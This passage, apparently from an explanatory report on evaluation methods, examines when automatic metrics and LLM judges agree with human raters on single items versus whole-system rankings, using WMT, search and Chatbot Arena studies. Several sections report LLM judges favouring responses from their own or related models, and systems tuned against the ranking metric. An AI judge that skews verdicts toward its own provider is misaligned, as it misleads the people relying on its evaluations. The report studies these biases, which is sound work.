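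Rule-based systems may also partly explain why BLEU's correlation with human scores has varied at WMT. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) cites a review by Ehud Reiter of ten years of English–German and German–English tests. BLEU's formula barely changed in that time, but the correlation changed every year and was low for most of 2006 to 2012. Strong rule-based systems with low BLEU scores took part in those years. By 2016 few remained, and most of the statistical systems outperformed them.

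### Correlations produced by outliers

Mathur and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which an unusual system makes a metric look better than it is. A metric that gives a very low score to one terrible system can have a high Pearson correlation with human scores even if it is useless for ranking the other systems. Suppose the metric scores of 20 systems are uncorrelated with their human scores. Adding one system that lies ten standard deviations below the average on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.83.

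To find outliers in WMT's 2019 data, the researchers measured how far each system's human score lay from the median:

z = (score − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

They removed systems with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. The median is safer here because outliers distort the mean and standard deviation more. They ignored metric scores at this step, because a system with a good human score and a bad metric score is evidence of a metric error and belongs in the test.

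| Metric | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | English–Kazakh, all 11 systems | Without 2 outliers | Gujarati–English, all 11 systems | Without 1 outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

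YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source instead of a reference, looked good on English–German only because it identified the outliers. Including the outliers also made differences between metrics look smaller. BLEU and YiSi-1 were 0.02 apart with the outliers and 0.11 apart without them. A second implementation of BLEU in the same test fell from 0.92 to 0.42 when the outliers were removed.

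On Gujarati–English, removing the outlier raised the correlations because most metrics had scored that system too high. Removing outliers can therefore hide a serious metric error as well as correct an inflated correlation, so a study should report correlations with and without outliers.

Including weak systems can also raise an LLM judge's measured agreement with human raters. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined a test of search systems in which an LLM judge, Umbrela, assessed whether passages were relevant to a query. Over all 75 systems, the ranking based on Umbrela's labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the ranking based on human labels. Tau was about 0.85 over the best 60 systems but only 0.51 over the best 20, where the two rankings disagreed on about one pair in four. A developer trying to beat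 the leading systems mostly needs to compare systems in this top group.

Some of the drop must be noise, because people had judged only 27 queries, too few to rank 20 similar systems reliably. WMT's organisers had seen the same pattern in 2019, when correlations in seven of 18 language pairs fell towards or below zero as they narrowed the test to the best four systems. Mathur and colleagues checked whether strong systems were really harder for metrics to rank by calculating correlations for every group of four neighbouring systems in the human ranking. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Correlations over four similar systems are too unstable to show whether metrics get worse as translations improve.

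Comparisons of two systems are more informative because developers use metrics to make them. Across all language pairs in the 2019 data, more than half of the statistically significant BLEU differences of up to 3 points were between systems whose human scores did not differ significantly. Published improvements are typically 1 to 2 points, and differences of that size matched a real improvement only about half the time. Checking with several metrics gives limited help, because more than half of the errors made by any one of five metrics were also made by all four others.

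### Bias that a larger test set cannot remove

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated how much of a metric's error would disappear with more data. They took 261 systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019 and paired those with the same year and source language, which gave 1,324 pairs. For each pair, they resampled the sentences and ratings 10,000 times and recorded which system the metric and the raters scored higher each time.

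This let them split the disagreement into bias, variance and noise. A metric is biased on a pair of systems if it usually ranks them in the opposite order from the raters. Variance comes from resamples in which the metric's ranking differs from its usual one, and noise from resamples in which the raters' ranking differs from theirs. The last row below is a simulated second round of human ratings, which is assumed to have zero bias.

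| Grader | Share of pairs in disagreement | Bias | Variance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.102 | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| chrF | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| BLEU | 0.141 | 0.127 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Human ratings | 0.065 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.019 |

With unlimited sentences and perfect human scores, BLEU would still choose the wrong system in 12.7% of pairs, compared with 14.1% in the actual data. WMT's test sets were already so large that adding sentences would barely improve BLEU's choices.

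Human ratings, by contrast, are right on average, but a small sample of them is unreliable. In the 2019 data, single ratings on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 28.8. With 100 ratings per system, the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of 28.8 × √(2/100), or 4.1 points. If one system is truly 1 point better, the raters will put it ahead only about 60% of the time.

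Now suppose that a metric, converted to the same scale, is biased by half a point towards the worse system, and that the difference it measures between the systems has a standard error of only 0.3. On average it puts the better system half a point ahead, and it ranks that system higher about 95% of the time, more often than the unbiased raters do. But if the bias is 1.5 points, the metric ranks the worse system higher 95% of the time, and adding sentences makes the wrong ranking even more likely.

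Averaged over the WMT pairs, BERTScore was as accurate as about 600 human ratings per system. Wei and Jia also calculated that it was as accurate as about 300 ratings from a perfect annotator, one who always gives a translation the average score that many raters would give it. Even perfect ratings leave some uncertainty, because a system translates some sentences better than others. Reliably detecting a difference of 1 point would take at least 10,000 perfect ratings, and the top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were all within 3 points of each other.

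These comparisons assume that the crowdworkers and researchers who rated the translations were unbiased. Professional linguists notice different errors and sometimes rank systems differently, so some apparent metric bias could be rater bias, and vice versa. The advantage also depends on the task. In a summarization dataset with 17 systems, the best metrics chose the wrong system in 29.6% of pairs, almost entirely because of bias, and none came close to expert raters at any number of ratings.

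Low variance can also make a metric look more trustworthy than it is. BERTScore showed a significant difference in more than half of the pairs of WMT systems for which human ratings showed none. Such a difference means that BERTScore would probably score the same system higher on new sentences, but that system might not be better.

### Too few systems to tell

Good agreement can also be hard to detect when few systems are compared. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) compared nine systems on 223 inputs, and three crowdworkers rated each text for adequacy, grammar and fluency. The study found that every correlation was significant for single texts, but only the one between METEOR and adequacy was significant for systems. That pair also had the highest correlation for single texts, at 0.73.

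With nine systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is higher after correcting for testing many correlations at once. Nine systems run on 223 inputs produce about 2,000 texts, and with that many, a correlation of 0.05 is significant if the texts are independent. A study could therefore report a system-level correlation of 0.65 as not significant and a sentence-level correlation of 0.10 as highly significant. The 95% confidence interval for 0.65 over nine systems runs from about −0.02 to 0.92, which is compatible with both no agreement and excellent agreement.

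*Human vs Automatic Metrics* therefore shows that the metrics' scores for single texts carried some information, but not that the scores matched human ratings less closely for whole systems than for single texts.

### Errors that follow the system

In an extreme case from search evaluation, the labels on single documents were bad, but the ranking of systems was still fairly good. A search system returns a list of documents for each query, and its score depends on how many relevant ones it finds and how high it places them. People can't read every document, so evaluators often count unlabeled documents as irrelevant.

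Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, tested this rule on data with full human labels by keeping 256 labels per query and counting all other documents as irrelevant. Agreement with the human labels was −0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It fell below 0 because a rule that gives every document the same label misses all the relevant ones. Yet when they ranked the systems on each query by the share of relevant documents in the first 50 results, the ranking correlated at 0.70 with the ranking from the full human labels.

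Much of the agreement comes from the 256 remaining labels, since a good system finds more of the documents that people had already marked as relevant. The missing labels also lowered most systems' scores by similar amounts. On a stricter measure, which considers only the first ten results and their order, the correlation was just 0.33. LLM judges had higher alphas, between 0.32 and 0.58, and higher correlations, from 0.85 to 0.90 over the first 50 results. Gienapp and colleagues think that the LLMs marked too many documents as relevant but did so equally for every system.

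Errors that look harmless can still affect some systems more than others. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, recalls a 2001 experiment that labelled randomly chosen documents from the participants' results as relevant. The labels weren't meant to favour any system, but they made the best systems look like the worst. Two other researchers later explained that systems scored well for returning the same documents as the others. This gave low scores to the best systems, which find relevant documents that the others miss, as well as to bad systems, which return irrelevant documents that no other system finds.

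A grader's errors also depend on the system when developers build the grader into it. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by letting Umbrela reorder every search system's results before judging them. The reordering improved the results by human standards, but tau dropped from about 0.85 to 0.63 over the best 60 systems and was −0.40 over the best five. Umbrela scored twelve systems above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but they scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

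Something similar may have happened at WMT in 2025. The organisers first ranked the translation systems with a combination of automatic metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking could favour systems that generate several translations and keep the one a metric scores highest. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, yet human raters placed it considerably below the best systems. Some participants had used one of the ranking's LLM-based metrics as a training reward, but Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues do not say whether Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers did.

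The automatic ranking also determined which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair. If the metrics underrated a system badly enough, people never rated it, so the mistake could not lower any metric's measured agreement with human ratings. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every submitted system except obviously bad outliers.

Anyone using a grader to rank systems should therefore check how many systems its validation included. For a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98 with nine systems and from 0.83 to 0.94 with fifty. The agreement should also hold among systems that differ as little as those being compared, and the validation should include human ratings for each kind of system.

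The safest comparison is between two versions of one program, because the grader is likely to make similar errors on both. Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU appropriate for tracking changes to a single system, but advised against using it to compare systems built on very different principles. They also approved of tuning a system's settings to raise its BLEU score, as long as no better metric existed. But after such tuning, a higher score is weak evidence that the new version is better, even within one program.

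## Do LLM judges show the same gap on model responses?

Some LLM judges show the same gap. In tests against human votes, several ranked models almost as people did but disagreed with about a third of the individual votes. METEOR similarly agreed with people more closely on systems than on sentences. Other LLM judges also got the ranking wrong. But when responses can be checked against a known answer, many judges agree with people on individual responses about as closely as people agree with each other.

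### The early leaderboards

Most of these tests take their human judgments from Chatbot Arena. In each contest there, called a battle, a user sends a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a rating for every model. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard replace the users with an LLM judge, such as GPT-4, which compares each model's response with that of a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena Hard has 500 harder ones. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports Spearman correlations of around 0.95 between the resulting leaderboards and Chatbot Arena's ranking.

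Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test questions, in 2023. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on more than 80% of individual comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

These results suggested that a judge could be wrong about one comparison in five and still produce a nearly perfect leaderboard, although the two figures come from different benchmarks. The leaderboards' developers had checked only their own combination of prompts and judge, usually GPT-4, so a user who switched to another judge had no reason to expect 0.95.

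### Testing judges as rankers

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested many more judges in *JuStRank*. They had 48 judges score the responses of 63 models to Arena Hard's 500 prompts, which produced 1.5 million scores. Eight judges were reward models, which are trained to output a quality score. The other 40 were ten LLMs, each given four kinds of instruction: to give a score from 0 to 100, to give a verbal grade from "very bad" to "very good", to answer yes or no to whether the response is good, or to compare the response with a reference model's.

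The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal grades, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's ranking. If there were no ties, it ordered about 91% of the model pairs as humans did. Several reward models with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well. The kind of instruction mattered nearly as much as the choice of LLM.

Gera and colleagues compared these results with RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two single responses. Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. This comparison is only suggestive, because the instructions differed somewhat between the two tests and some reward models may have been fitted too closely to RewardBench.

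The divergence can arise because a judge's errors may cancel out or favour one model. Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 prompts and prefer A on 55. One judge gets 20 comparisons wrong, ten in favour of each model, so A still wins 55. Another judge also gets 20 wrong, but all in favour of B, so A wins only 35. Both judges are 80% accurate on single comparisons, but they reach opposite conclusions about which model is better.

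Gera and colleagues measured such leanings by comparing each model's win rates according to a judge with its win rates according to human voters. Most judges greatly overrated Athene-70B, and many put it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Judges that treated the models more unevenly tended to produce worse rankings (r = −0.56).

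Judges also differed in what the study calls decisiveness. When human voters preferred one model to another in about 80% of battles, Llama 3.1 405B typically preferred it in more than 90%. More decisive judges tended to rank models better (r = 0.55). Exaggerating a real difference keeps two models in the same order and makes the difference visible with fewer prompts.

Gao and colleagues tested twelve LLM judges on 18 models that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena. Here are the Spearman correlations with the human ranking for six of the judges, each comparing responses in pairs.

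| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

Weak judges remained unreliable even when their scores were averaged over hundreds of prompts. How the scores were combined also mattered. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the AlpacaEval responses one at a time, the models' average scores correlated with the human ranking at only 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the researchers used the same scores only to decide which of two models had won each prompt. Gao and colleagues found that smaller open models, as judges, give most responses very similar scores, so the averages barely separate the models being judged, while prompt-by-prompt comparisons preserve the small differences.

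For models of similar quality, the rankings were much worse. Gao and colleagues recomputed tau using only pairs of models with similar human ratings, leaving out pairs that voters had not clearly separated. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 for pairs whose ratings differed by about 40 points. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of battles. Many developers compare models closer than that, such as two versions of the same model.

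The study also compares the two levels more cleanly than it does with RewardBench, by using the same responses for both. The responses come from 22 systems in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences. Gao and colleagues ranked the judges by how many of the human preferences they matched, then by how well their combined verdicts reproduced the human ranking of the systems. The two rankings of judges differed substantially. The second closely resembled the ranking of judges from the Chatbot Arena test, which used other systems and prompts. Chance would produce some difference even if both tests measured the same ability, but it doesn't explain why two system-level tests on different data agreed better than two tests at different levels on the same data.

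### Five judges on 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim's November 2026 study is the most direct test of whether METEOR's pattern recurs, because they measured both levels on the same battles. They used Chatbot Arena battles from 2025 between nine models, and 33 of the 36 possible pairs had enough battles to include. Five LLM judges read the prompt and both responses in 4,000 battles, without the models' names, and chose a winner or declared a tie. Each judge evaluated every battle twice, with the responses in opposite order, and the result counted as a tie unless both verdicts named the same winner.

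Before collecting any of these verdicts, Han and Kim recorded their prediction that the usual pattern would hold, with a median kappa below 0.6 on single verdicts and a median tau above 0.8 on the ranking of models. The median kappa was low, at 0.22, but the prediction failed because the median tau was only 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa | Ties | Agreement with the vote when the judge picks a winner (estimate) | Tau | Model pairs in the human order |
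|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 14.9% | 70% | 0.889 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 17.5% | 69% | 0.889 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 13.3% | 64% | 0.667 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 11.6% | 63% | 0.667 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 22.1% | 54% | 0.167 | 21 of 36 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed much the same gap as METEOR. When they picked a winner, they contradicted about 30% of the human votes, yet they put all but two pairs of models in the human order. GPT-6 Luna did badly on both single votes and the ranking of models. It put 21 pairs in the human order, compared with about 18 expected from random guessing.

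The judges that agreed more with human raters on single verdicts also ranked the models better, unlike in the two earlier studies. With only five judges, this may be chance.

Part of the shortfall in tau may come from the votes. Voters had a statistically significant preference in only 23 of the 33 pairs, so some of the human order was itself uncertain. On those 23 pairs, Opus reached a significant result 17 times and was right 15 times, while Sonnet was right in 17 of 19. Without Luna, the median tau rises to 0.778, just below the 0.8 threshold. With nine models, one more correctly ordered pair would raise a single ranking's tau from 0.778 to 0.833.

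Tau also gives lower values than the Spearman correlation, the measure used for the early leaderboards' high scores. Haiku has a tau of 0.889 and a Spearman correlation of 0.967, while Sonnet has a tau of 0.667 and a Spearman correlation of 0.783. The median judge in this study therefore did clearly worse than the leaderboards' 0.95, but the gap is smaller than comparing its tau of 0.67 with 0.95 would suggest.

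### Why a kappa of 0.2 is not a correlation of 0.2

A kappa of 0.22 looks even worse than METEOR's sentence-level correlation of 0.331, but the two numbers are on different scales. Ties account for some of the difference. The study left out battles in which the user declared a tie, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. Let t be the share of battles that the judge ties, and a the share of its other verdicts that match the vote. If the first and second responses win equally often, then

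κ = (1 − t)(2a − 1) / (1 + t)

Sonnet called 13.3% of battles ties and had a kappa of 0.217, so a, the share of its picks that matched the vote, is about 0.64. The estimates in the table come from the same calculation. Even if Sonnet had matched the vote every time it picked a winner, its ties would have limited its kappa to 0.77.

The correction for chance accounts for more. Without ties, kappa is 2a − 1, where a is the proportion of items on which the judge and the human rater agree, so a kappa of 0.2 means 60% agreement and a kappa of 0.6 means 80%. By the rough conversion used earlier for translation metrics, 60% agreement corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.31. If Sonnet's ties count as half right, its agreement is 62%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.38.

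Sonnet's verdicts on single battles were therefore about as informative as METEOR's scores for single sentences. The comparison is rough, because METEOR's figure is a correlation across sentences from the same system, while a battle compares two responses to the same prompt.

### Provider preferences

Han and Kim also checked whether the judge consistently preferred some providers' models, since such a preference would not cancel out over many battles. They scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculated how much higher each provider's models scored with the judge than with the voters.

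| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.062 | −0.105 | −0.110 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.032 | −0.066 | −0.104 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.169 | −0.154 | +0.072 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.190 | −0.159 | +0.101 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.145 | −0.125 | +0.245 |

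Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's models. If voters prefer an Anthropic model in 40% of its battles, a shift of 0.245 raises its score to about 0.65, turning a clear loss into a clear win. Human voters put the three Anthropic models in the last three places. Moving all three to the top while keeping the other models in the same order would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs and reduce tau to zero. Luna's preference for Anthropic could therefore explain most of the 15 pairs it ordered wrongly.

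Han and Kim can't tell whether this preference came from Luna itself or from running it with reasoning turned off. Haiku also ran without reasoning and ranked the models well, so turning reasoning off does not make every judge rank models badly.

Opus and Sonnet, both Anthropic models, also favoured Anthropic's models. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, and both judges ranked it fourth. Haiku, another Anthropic model, scored the company's models lower than the voters did. Gera and colleagues likewise found that some judges favoured responses from their own underlying model, but they found no consistent effect. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for measuring this tendency, called self-bias.

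Decisiveness could also explain the results for Flash-Lite and Haiku. Voters put the Google and OpenAI models in the first four places, followed by Alibaba's, Mistral's and Anthropic's. Both judges overrated the providers that voters ranked highest and underrated the others, as a decisive judge would. Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google, its own provider, may therefore partly exaggerate a lead that voters also saw. Gera and colleagues corrected for decisiveness before measuring bias, but Han and Kim's figures are plain differences from the voters' scores, so they combine decisiveness and bias.

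This also makes the two high taus less reassuring. Underrating Anthropic's models barely lowers a judge's tau when voters already rank those models last. If the test had included an Anthropic model that voters ranked first, the same bias could have made Flash-Lite and Haiku disagree with voters on several pairs. The study's confidence intervals don't account for this, because they come from resampling battles among the same nine models.

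A user without human votes might check a judge by repeating the comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs with a significant human preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including one that both got wrong, so the second judge added nothing. Either of them agreed with Luna on only eight pairs, and seven of those shared conclusions were correct. Disagreement with the second judge revealed many of Luna's mistakes, but agreement did not prove a conclusion right. A majority vote of all five judges reached a tau of 0.778, below the best two judges on their own.

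### One vote per battle

Each battle has one vote from one user, who may have misread a response or have unusual taste, so some of the single-verdict disagreements may not be the judges' mistakes. The number of verdicts a judge needs gives some evidence of how many are.

Suppose a judge's disagreements with the votes were random. If the judge matches the vote with probability a, and model A gets a share w of the votes, then A's win rate according to the judge is

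wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = ½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

With Haiku's *a* of about 0.69, a model with 60% of the votes would win only 54% of Haiku's verdicts. Reliably distinguishing that from 50% would take several hundred verdicts.

But Haiku and Flash-Lite needed far fewer. Han and Kim drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles for each pair and checked how often the sample named the model that voters preferred overall. On 22 of the 23 pairs where voters favoured one model by at least 60% to 40%, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to name that model in 95% of samples. With human votes, eight of those pairs needed 50 or more battles. So the two judges' disagreements with voters can't have been random. The judges sided with the generally preferred model more consistently than individual voters did, and variation in the votes therefore probably accounts for much of their low kappa.

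The other judges did much worse on the same test. Sonnet failed to reach 95% on six pairs at any sample size, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

Flash-Lite, Haiku and Luna also tended to disagree with the vote on the same battles. Of the battles where all three picked a winner, they all contradicted the vote in 15.8%, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. The judges might share a bias, or the voter might have chosen a response that most people would consider worse.

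The team that runs Chatbot Arena found something similar with more judges. In its September 2026 analysis, which Han and Kim summarise, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Some battles included a response that one of the judges had written, and most judges favoured their own responses and those of related models.

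Unanimous judges disagreed with the human vote in 39% of these battles, but one vote per battle can't show how often they were mistaken. If users were divided about 61 to 39 on each battle, the judges could have sided with the majority every time. If instead 80% of users would typically have chosen the same response, the judges must have sided with the majority only about 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 ≈ 0.61.

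Users also vote for the response they like, which may not be the more accurate one. The larger models, Opus and Sonnet, agreed with voters less than Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than to presentation, but they did not test this.

### Tasks with a known answer

Agreement on single responses can be much higher. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) gave 54 LLM judges 1,994 answers to questions about technical documents, company files and general knowledge. Each judge compared the answers with correct reference answers, as did three human experts. The experts scored an answer 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or contradicted the facts.

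The experts agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.801. Half of the 54 judges had similar kappas, between 0.75 and 0.81.

| Judge | Correlation with the experts' average score | Average kappa with single experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.862 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.800 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.670 | 0.532 |

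Correlation and kappa can rank judges differently, as they do for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. *Judge's Verdict* illustrates one reason with a hypothetical judge that scores every response 0.3 points too low. That judge has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

Several things made agreement easier here than on Chatbot Arena. The judges and experts could see a correct answer, and the experts had trained on examples and completed a trial phase. Chatbot Arena's users had none of this guidance. The answers here also varied widely in quality, because some models had to answer from memory while others were given the right document, whereas the study by Han and Kim compared nine strong models with each other.

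LLM judges can also agree fairly well with people on longer work if they have detailed criteria. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge graded answers to German law exams on ten criteria, such as whether the answer identifies the legal issues and applies the law to the facts. On 45 answers with three independent human reviews each, its grades had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with the human grades. Law exams are hard to grade consistently. In an earlier study that *BenGER* cites, 23 people graded the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

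Neither study shows whether there is a gap between levels. *Judge's Verdict* doesn't rank systems. *BenGER* ranks twelve models and finds the order stable across six judges, but only 15 of the 45 answers with human reviews came from models, too few to establish a human ranking. Agreement between judges can't replace a human ranking. In Pires, Bonás and colleagues' *Magis-Bench* (2026), four LLM judges graded 23 models on Brazilian exams for judicial posts and ranked them almost identically, with a tau of at least 0.897 between any two judges. No person graded the responses, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree with each other and all be wrong.

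### How often METEOR's pattern recurs

Few studies have compared judges with people on both single items and overall rankings using the same responses, so nobody can yet reliably say how often the gap occurs. In Han and Kim's study, two of five judges clearly showed it, agreeing only weakly with single votes but producing a nearly correct ranking. Opus and Sonnet showed it less clearly, and Luna did not. In the tests by Gera and Gao and their colleagues, the better judges ranked models well when the models differed widely in quality, but several weaker judges ranked them poorly even when scores were averaged over hundreds of prompts.

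The gap is most likely to appear when individual votes vary a lot, the models clearly differ in quality, and the judge isn't strongly biased for or against any of them. A strong bias can make the ranking as unreliable as the single verdicts. When the judge has clear criteria and a correct answer to compare with, single verdicts can be good enough that little gap remains.

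## Where does the comparison with translation segments fail?

An LLM judge grading model responses differs from METEOR grading translated sentences in at least seven ways. Some should narrow the gap between a grader's reliability on single items and its reliability on whole systems, while others should widen the gap or even reverse it, making the judge's ranking of systems less reliable than its verdicts on single responses.

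| Difference | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| A judge reads the request and the answer instead of matching words | Narrower |
| Different prompts call for different standards | Wider or hidden, depending on how the scores are grouped |
| Some answers are verifiably right or wrong | Narrower, sometimes almost closed |
| A judge may favour related models, longer answers or a certain style | Reversed, if the same models always benefit |
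| Different judges make the same errors | Little change, even with a panel of judges |
| Judges give coarse scores with many ties | Wider |
| Developers train or select models using the judge | Reversed |

### Reading an answer instead of matching words

BLEU and METEOR can only measure how far a translation's words overlap with a reference. Open-ended responses often have no single reference to match, as Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. For example, two good ways to decline an invitation may share hardly any words. A language-model judge can read the request and accept both, so it should avoid the mistake BLEU made with the translation about two factory closures, which scored low only because it paraphrased the reference. Among similar systems, such mistakes mostly cancel out in the averages, so avoiding them should help more with single items than with rankings.

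How well an LLM judge performs depends on what it has to work out. Li and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities but no written reasoning, alongside sixteen other judges. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 Astra when the verdict could be read directly from the text, as in checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. On long passages of prose with no reference to check against, every LLM judge tested was near chance but still gave confident verdicts.

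LLM judges also react to surface changes that don't affect whether code works. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges on code, and all of them gave unstable judgments when the researchers renamed variables, added misleading comments or swapped the order of the responses.

### Different standards for different prompts

A good translation expresses the meaning of the source in good language, whatever the source is about. The standard for a good response to a prompt depends on what the prompt asks for, such as a valid proof or a poem that pleases its reader.

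People agree much more about some standards than about others. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyses datasets in which several people rated the same responses. In one, MultiPref, the raters were fully consistent about harmlessness on 87% of examples but took opposite sides about helpfulness on 43%. Even a judge that always matched the majority would agree with individual raters far more often on harmlessness than on helpfulness.

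A judge's accuracy varies by task too. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested judges on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four responses to a prompt and must give the good one the highest score. GPT-5.4 did so on 71.7% of prompts overall, but on only 34.0% of those with exact formatting rules. Adding one sentence that told it to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning was valid raised its accuracy on mathematics by 12 points.

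Mixing different kinds of prompts can widen the gap. Suppose a judge grades code more harshly than poems but ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. If all models answer the same prompts, the harshness affects them all equally, and the judge still ranks the models correctly. Among one model's responses, though, the judge may score good code below a mediocre poem, which lowers the within-system correlation.

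Mixing tasks can also hide a bad ranking on one of them. A judge that is right on 95% of mathematics comparisons and 55% of writing comparisons is right on 75% of an even mix. If the same models happen to be best at both, the overall ranking may look fine even though the judge can barely compare models on writing. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that the order of 21 judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but twentieth at identifying correct answers on JudgeBench.

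### Answers that are verifiably right or wrong

JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is objectively correct and the other is plausible but wrong. These labels are far less noisy than one person's preference, so a judge's low score mostly reflects its own errors.

The table gives the percentage of items each judge got right. For the commercial models, the JudgeBench figures come from Norman and colleagues, and the RewardBench 2 figures come from Lail and Markham (GPT-5.4) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (GPT-4o). The rest come from Nandakishore's *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The tests differed in their details, so small differences in scores mean little.

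| Judge | JudgeBench (chance: 50%) | RewardBench 2 (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (reward model) | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 67.5 |

The best judges are wrong on about one JudgeBench pair in 25, which leaves little room for a gap between average agreement with humans and accuracy on single items like these. GPT-4o, from 2024, was wrong on one in three. Norman and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2026 with the models' reasoning switched off, so newer judges that reason first may do better still.

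Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences less well. It agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding those that people called ties, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the three verdicts were equally common, correcting 84.9% for chance would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from the human ties, which the percentage excludes and kappa seems to include.

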